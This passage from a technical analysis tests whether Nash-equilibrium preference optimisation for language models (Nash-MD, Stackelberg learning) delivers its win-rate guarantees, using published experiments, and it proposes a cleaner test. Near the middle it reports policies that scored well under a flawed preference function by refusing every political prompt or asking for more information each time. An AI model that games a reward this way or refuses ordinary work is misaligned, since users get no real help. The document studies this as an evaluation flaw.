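| SPPO | given | fits every update exactly | average policy, plain game | errors in P-hat, finite K, approximate Z |

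## What measured win rates say about the guarantee

To check the guarantee on a finished policy, a developer would need to know its lowest win rate against any opponent under P*. Experiments usually measure win rates against only a few chosen opponents, with another language model as the judge.

The two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. In the two-to-one cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. If a benchmark's only opponent always answers B, a policy that always answers A scores 67%, while the Nash policy scores 50%. But a rival that always answers C beats the A policy two-thirds of the time, while every rival beats the Nash policy exactly half the time.

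Wins over chosen opponents therefore can't confirm the guarantee, however many there are. One loss can refute it, but only if the loss is under P* and is too large for the KL penalty to explain. The penalty can explain a large loss when the opponent is a much larger model. The policy that Ye and colleagues trained won 17.7% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. At η = 125, the regularised guarantee allows this score if GPT-4's KL divergence from the reference is at least 40 higher than the trained policy's. The two Gemma models they measured were 456 apart in KL divergence.

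### The same policies under two judges

In the most informative early experiment, Munos and colleagues (2024) compared 14 summarisation models in every pairing, first using P-hat and then PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Twelve of the models were trained on P-hat. The other two were the starting model and a model trained on a reward model fitted to the same human comparisons as P-hat.

The Nash-MD models differ in how much weight the opponent's mixture gives the reference policy. A weight of 0 means self-play, and a weight of 1 means training only against the reference. The table lists each policy's win rate over the reward-trained model and its lowest win rate against any of the other 13 policies.

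| Policy | Over reward-trained model, P-hat | Over reward-trained model, PaLM 2 | Lowest, P-hat | Lowest, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 74.1% | 48.9% | 45.3% | 40.8% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.125 | 76.9% | 59.8% | 52.9% | 53.0% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.25 | 75.2% | 51.9% | 47.1% | 42.5% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.375 | 74.4% | 56.1% | 46.9% | 47.0% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.5 | 66.1% | 50.1% | 35.4% | 36.9% |
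| Trained only against the reference | 16.7% | 14.8% | 7.9% | 14.8% |

The sampling error is at most about three points under P-hat and two under PaLM 2.

The P-hat figures appear to be plain win rates, although Munos and colleagues label them regularised payoffs, which would make the two judges hard to compare. A policy has to move away from the reference to beat it, and regularisation penalises that move. With complementary preferences, the policy's regularised payoff against the reference therefore can't exceed about 1 − log(η)/η. At η = 125 this limit is 96.1%, but the reported figure for Nash-MD with weight 0.125 is 98.6%.

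Self-play's win rate against the reward-trained model was 25 points lower when PaLM 2 was the judge than when P-hat was. Since a win rate is an average of preference probabilities, P-hat and PaLM 2 must differ by at least 25 points on average over those pairs of summaries. If PaLM 2's preferences were the truth, the simple bound for the plug-in solution could not guarantee a win rate above 25%.

Some loss is expected here, because self-play had optimised for P-hat and the reward-trained model had not. But self-play also lost much of its lead over Nash-MD with weight 0.625, which was trained on P-hat too. It won 75.6% of their comparisons under P-hat and only 54.9% under PaLM 2. In general, policies trained mostly against themselves lost part of their lead over policies trained mostly against the reference. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, but so could a bias in PaLM 2. Random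 noise in PaLM 2's judgements is a less likely cause, because it would pull every win rate towards one half, and the win rate of the policy trained only against the reference moved slightly away from one half.

The lowest win rates changed much less. Nash-MD with weight 0.125 beat all 13 other models under both judges, so in a game limited to these 14 models, always choosing it is an equilibrium under either judge. This gives some support to the view that the guarantee carries over. However, its narrowest win under PaLM 2 was barely outside the sampling error, and its narrowest win under P-hat was within it. None of the other models had been trained against the finished policy or on PaLM 2's preferences.

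A high win rate against one opponent can be a poor guide to performance against others. The policy trained only against the reference beat the starting model in 94.3% of comparisons judged by PaLM 2, but won only 14.8% against the reward-trained model. Munos and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted to the learned preference model and to its one opponent. Overfitting to the preference model can't be the main problem, because that model also rated this policy far below the others. A more likely reason is that a policy that already wins more than 90% of the time gets little further training signal from the same opponent.

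Ye and colleagues also used two judges, but each judge compared the policy with a different opponent, so the difference between the two scores does not measure how much changing the judge lowered the policy's score.

### A rival that wins under the training preferences

A newer experiment, in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, keeps the same judge. It uses a Leader and a Follower, as in the disagreement game of Formenti and colleagues, but here the Follower tries to improve on the Leader's answer, and the Leader learns to give answers that are hard to improve on. In practice, one language model plays both roles with different instructions.

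The researchers compared this method with Nash-MD on a preference function built from five reward models, which they had fitted to human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Simpler and shorter answers counted as better. The probability that one response beats another is the share of the five models that score the first at least as high as the second. When the researchers compared 20 responses to each prompt, they found a cycle in the preferences for 57% of prompts.

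This function both rewarded the policies and scored the results, so P-hat and P* are the same in this experiment. Any shortfall must therefore come from the training or the KL penalty. The table gives Nash-MD's win rates for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model.

| Model size | Over the starting model | Over a reward-trained model | Over the Leader | Over the Follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
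| 0.5 billion | 72.1% | 60.7% | 49.7% | 40.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 79.1% | 80.3% | 62.3% | 48.9% |
| 3 billion | 80.1% | 82.7% | 63.8% | 50.7% |

In these comparisons, the Follower revised its own Leader's answer without access to Nash-MD's. The two steps together define a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, so the Follower counts as a rival policy under the guarantee. At 0.5 billion parameters, it beat Nash-MD 59.4% of the time, which is more often than any policy could beat an unregularised Nash policy.

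The KL penalty allows some losses, but it was very weak in this experiment, with η = 1,000. It could explain a shortfall of 9.4 points only if the Follower's KL divergence from the reference were at least 94 higher than Nash-MD's. The paper does not report these divergences, so a difference that large remains possible for long answers.

A simpler explanation is that the researchers chose their settings by win rate against one fixed opponent, the starting model. Choosing this way can favour a policy that other rivals beat easily. The Nash-MD run with the highest win rate had a mixture weight of 0.75, so its opponent during training was mostly the reference policy. In the earlier experiment, the Nash-MD model with this weight won only 28.4% of comparisons with the reward-trained model, as judged by PaLM 2.

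The Follower did not seem to be exploiting cycles. When it revised Nash-MD's answers instead of its own Leader's, it won 60.0% of the time, almost the same as before. By contrast, in the two-to-one cycle, seeing the Nash policy's answer raises a rival's win rate from half to two-thirds. The Follower probably won because it wrote better answers by the preference function's standards. But it had trained only on its own Leader's answers, and might have learned to exploit Nash-MD's if it had trained on those too.

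Those standards were sometimes poor. The reward-trained 0.5-billion-parameter model beat the starting model in 59% of comparisons, although it answered every prompt with the same refusal to discuss politics. At 1.5 billion parameters, one version of the Leader won 85% by answering every prompt with a short request for more information. Two of the five attributes favour short and simple answers, so these replies scored well. A policy could satisfy the guarantee exactly under such a function and still be useless to people.

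The researchers also ran their method on an 8-billion-parameter model. A 70-billion-parameter model chose between responses during training, and GPT-4 was the separate judge. On AlpacaEval 2, the starting model had a win rate of 14.3%, the Leader 25.6% and the Follower 34.5%, so revision still helped under a different judge. However, on another benchmark, the Follower met all the checkable instructions in only 61.9% of prompts, compared with 71.7% for the Leader. This comparison did not include a Nash policy.

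### Explaining a 45% win rate

Formenti and colleagues report an apparent counterexample to the guarantee. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with Nash-MD. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the oracle, this Nash policy won 45.08% of comparisons with a Stackelberg Leader and 45.11% with their own Leader, which had learned only to avoid disagreement within an ensemble of preference models.

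Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though not by a wide margin. The test used 500 prompts, with one pair of answers to each and 11 oracle verdicts on each pair. Repeated verdicts make the judgement of each pair less noisy, but they do not show how the policies compare on other prompts. The standard error could be as large as 2.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 49.5%. The two results also share the same Nash policy and the same prompts, so they are not independent. A second training run might differ by more than the interval suggests.

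Training length matters more. Formenti and colleagues trained their Nash policy for 63 optimisation steps over 2,000 prompts, which gave it little chance to approach any equilibrium. Munos and colleagues used 10,000 steps. In the Stackelberg experiments at the same model size, Nash-MD ran for 1,500 steps and beat the Leader 62.3% of the time. Those experiments used another preference function and judged the policies with the same signal used to train them, so the extra steps may not explain the whole difference.

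The KL penalty doesn't easily explain the losses either. The published settings for the Nash policy omit the penalty's weight, but a shortfall of 4.9 points would require the rival's KL divergence from the reference to be at least 6 higher than the Nash policy's at η = 125, and 49 higher at η = 1,000. The Stackelberg Leader trained for only 63 steps, so it probably didn't move that far from the reference. The disagreement-trained Leader trained for 500 steps, which gave it more opportunity to do so. It could also write up to 1,500 tokens per answer, compared with 512 for the Nash policy and the Stackelberg Leader. That difference might have affected the oracle's verdicts, but it can't explain the Nash policy's loss to the Stackelberg Leader.

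Error in the preference model is large enough to be the cause. The individual models in the ensemble agreed with the oracle on only about 75% of held-out pairs, and an average error of five percentage points on the relevant pairs would turn a tie under P-hat into a 45% win rate under the oracle. But the Stackelberg Leader was optimised for the same preference model and still won, so error in P-hat can explain the result only if it hurt the Nash policy more than the Leader.

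Formenti and colleagues could separate these explanations by scoring the same 500 pairs with P-hat, the preference model used in training, which requires no new oracle judgments. If the Nash policy wins at least half of those comparisons, its losses under the oracle come from errors in P-hat. If it loses under P-hat too, the cause is the training or the KL penalty. Until then, the 45% result is weak evidence against the guarantee, because the policy was probably far from the equilibrium that the guarantee describes.

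### A direct test

An experiment that tests the guarantee itself needs a P* that researchers can query as often as they like and a rival policy that trains against the finished one.

1. Fix P* as a known function that contains cycles, such as the five-attribute function above.
2. Sample pairs of responses from the reference policy and draw each label at random with the probability given by P*. Build datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 labels.
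3. Fit P-hat to each dataset and train a policy on it. Train one more policy on P* itself.
4. Freeze each policy and train several rivals to beat it under P*.
5. Record the strongest rival's win rate under P* on new prompts.

The policy trained on P* has no estimation error, so it serves as a control. If the strongest rival won 53% of comparisons with the control and 60% with the policy trained on 1,000 labels, the second policy would fall ten points short of 50%. Optimisation and the KL penalty would account for about three of those points, and the shortage of labels for roughly seven.

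Training a rival is simpler than training a Nash policy because the opponent is frozen. Each response therefore has a fixed average reward, which is its win rate against the frozen policy. One rival should start as a copy of that policy, so that its win rate starts at 50%. The researchers should choose the strongest rival on one set of prompts and score it on another, because the score that got it chosen will be inflated by chance. With 2,500 scoring prompts, the standard error of the win rate is at most one percentage point.

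Even a careful search for rivals gives only a lower bound on exploitability, the highest win rate that any rival can achieve against the policy. A trained rival that wins 58% shows that the policy can't guarantee more than 42%, but if the strongest one found wins only 51%, a better one may still exist. In experiments by Munos and colleagues, the policy trained only to beat the reference did so 93.3% of the time under P-hat, while Nash-MD with weight 0.125 beat it 98.6% of the time. The KL penalty may explain part of the gap, but the first policy's win rate still underestimates the reference's exploitability by at least five points.

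Rare responses cause a more serious problem, because a trained rival may never sample the response that would win. The researchers choose P*, so they can check for this by planting a weakness. For instance, they could make P* strongly prefer answers that end with a particular phrase, then try rarer phrases until the trained rivals stop finding them. This would show which kinds of weakness the search can detect.

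A rival policy that needs no training would help test the regularised guarantee. For each prompt, it draws 64 responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest win rate over the frozen policy under P*. The rival's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2. At η = 125, the exact regularised equilibrium must therefore win at least 47.5% of comparisons with this rival, and the KL penalty could not explain a lower win rate.

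Simpler experiments already cover parts of this design. The six-action simulations of Wu and colleagues are small enough to compute the best response exactly. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of labels, but they measured average reward and trained no rivals. Adding the rivals should be feasible for small models. The main comparisons in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, including the search for good settings, took about 4,000 GPU-hours on a machine with eight consumer graphics cards.
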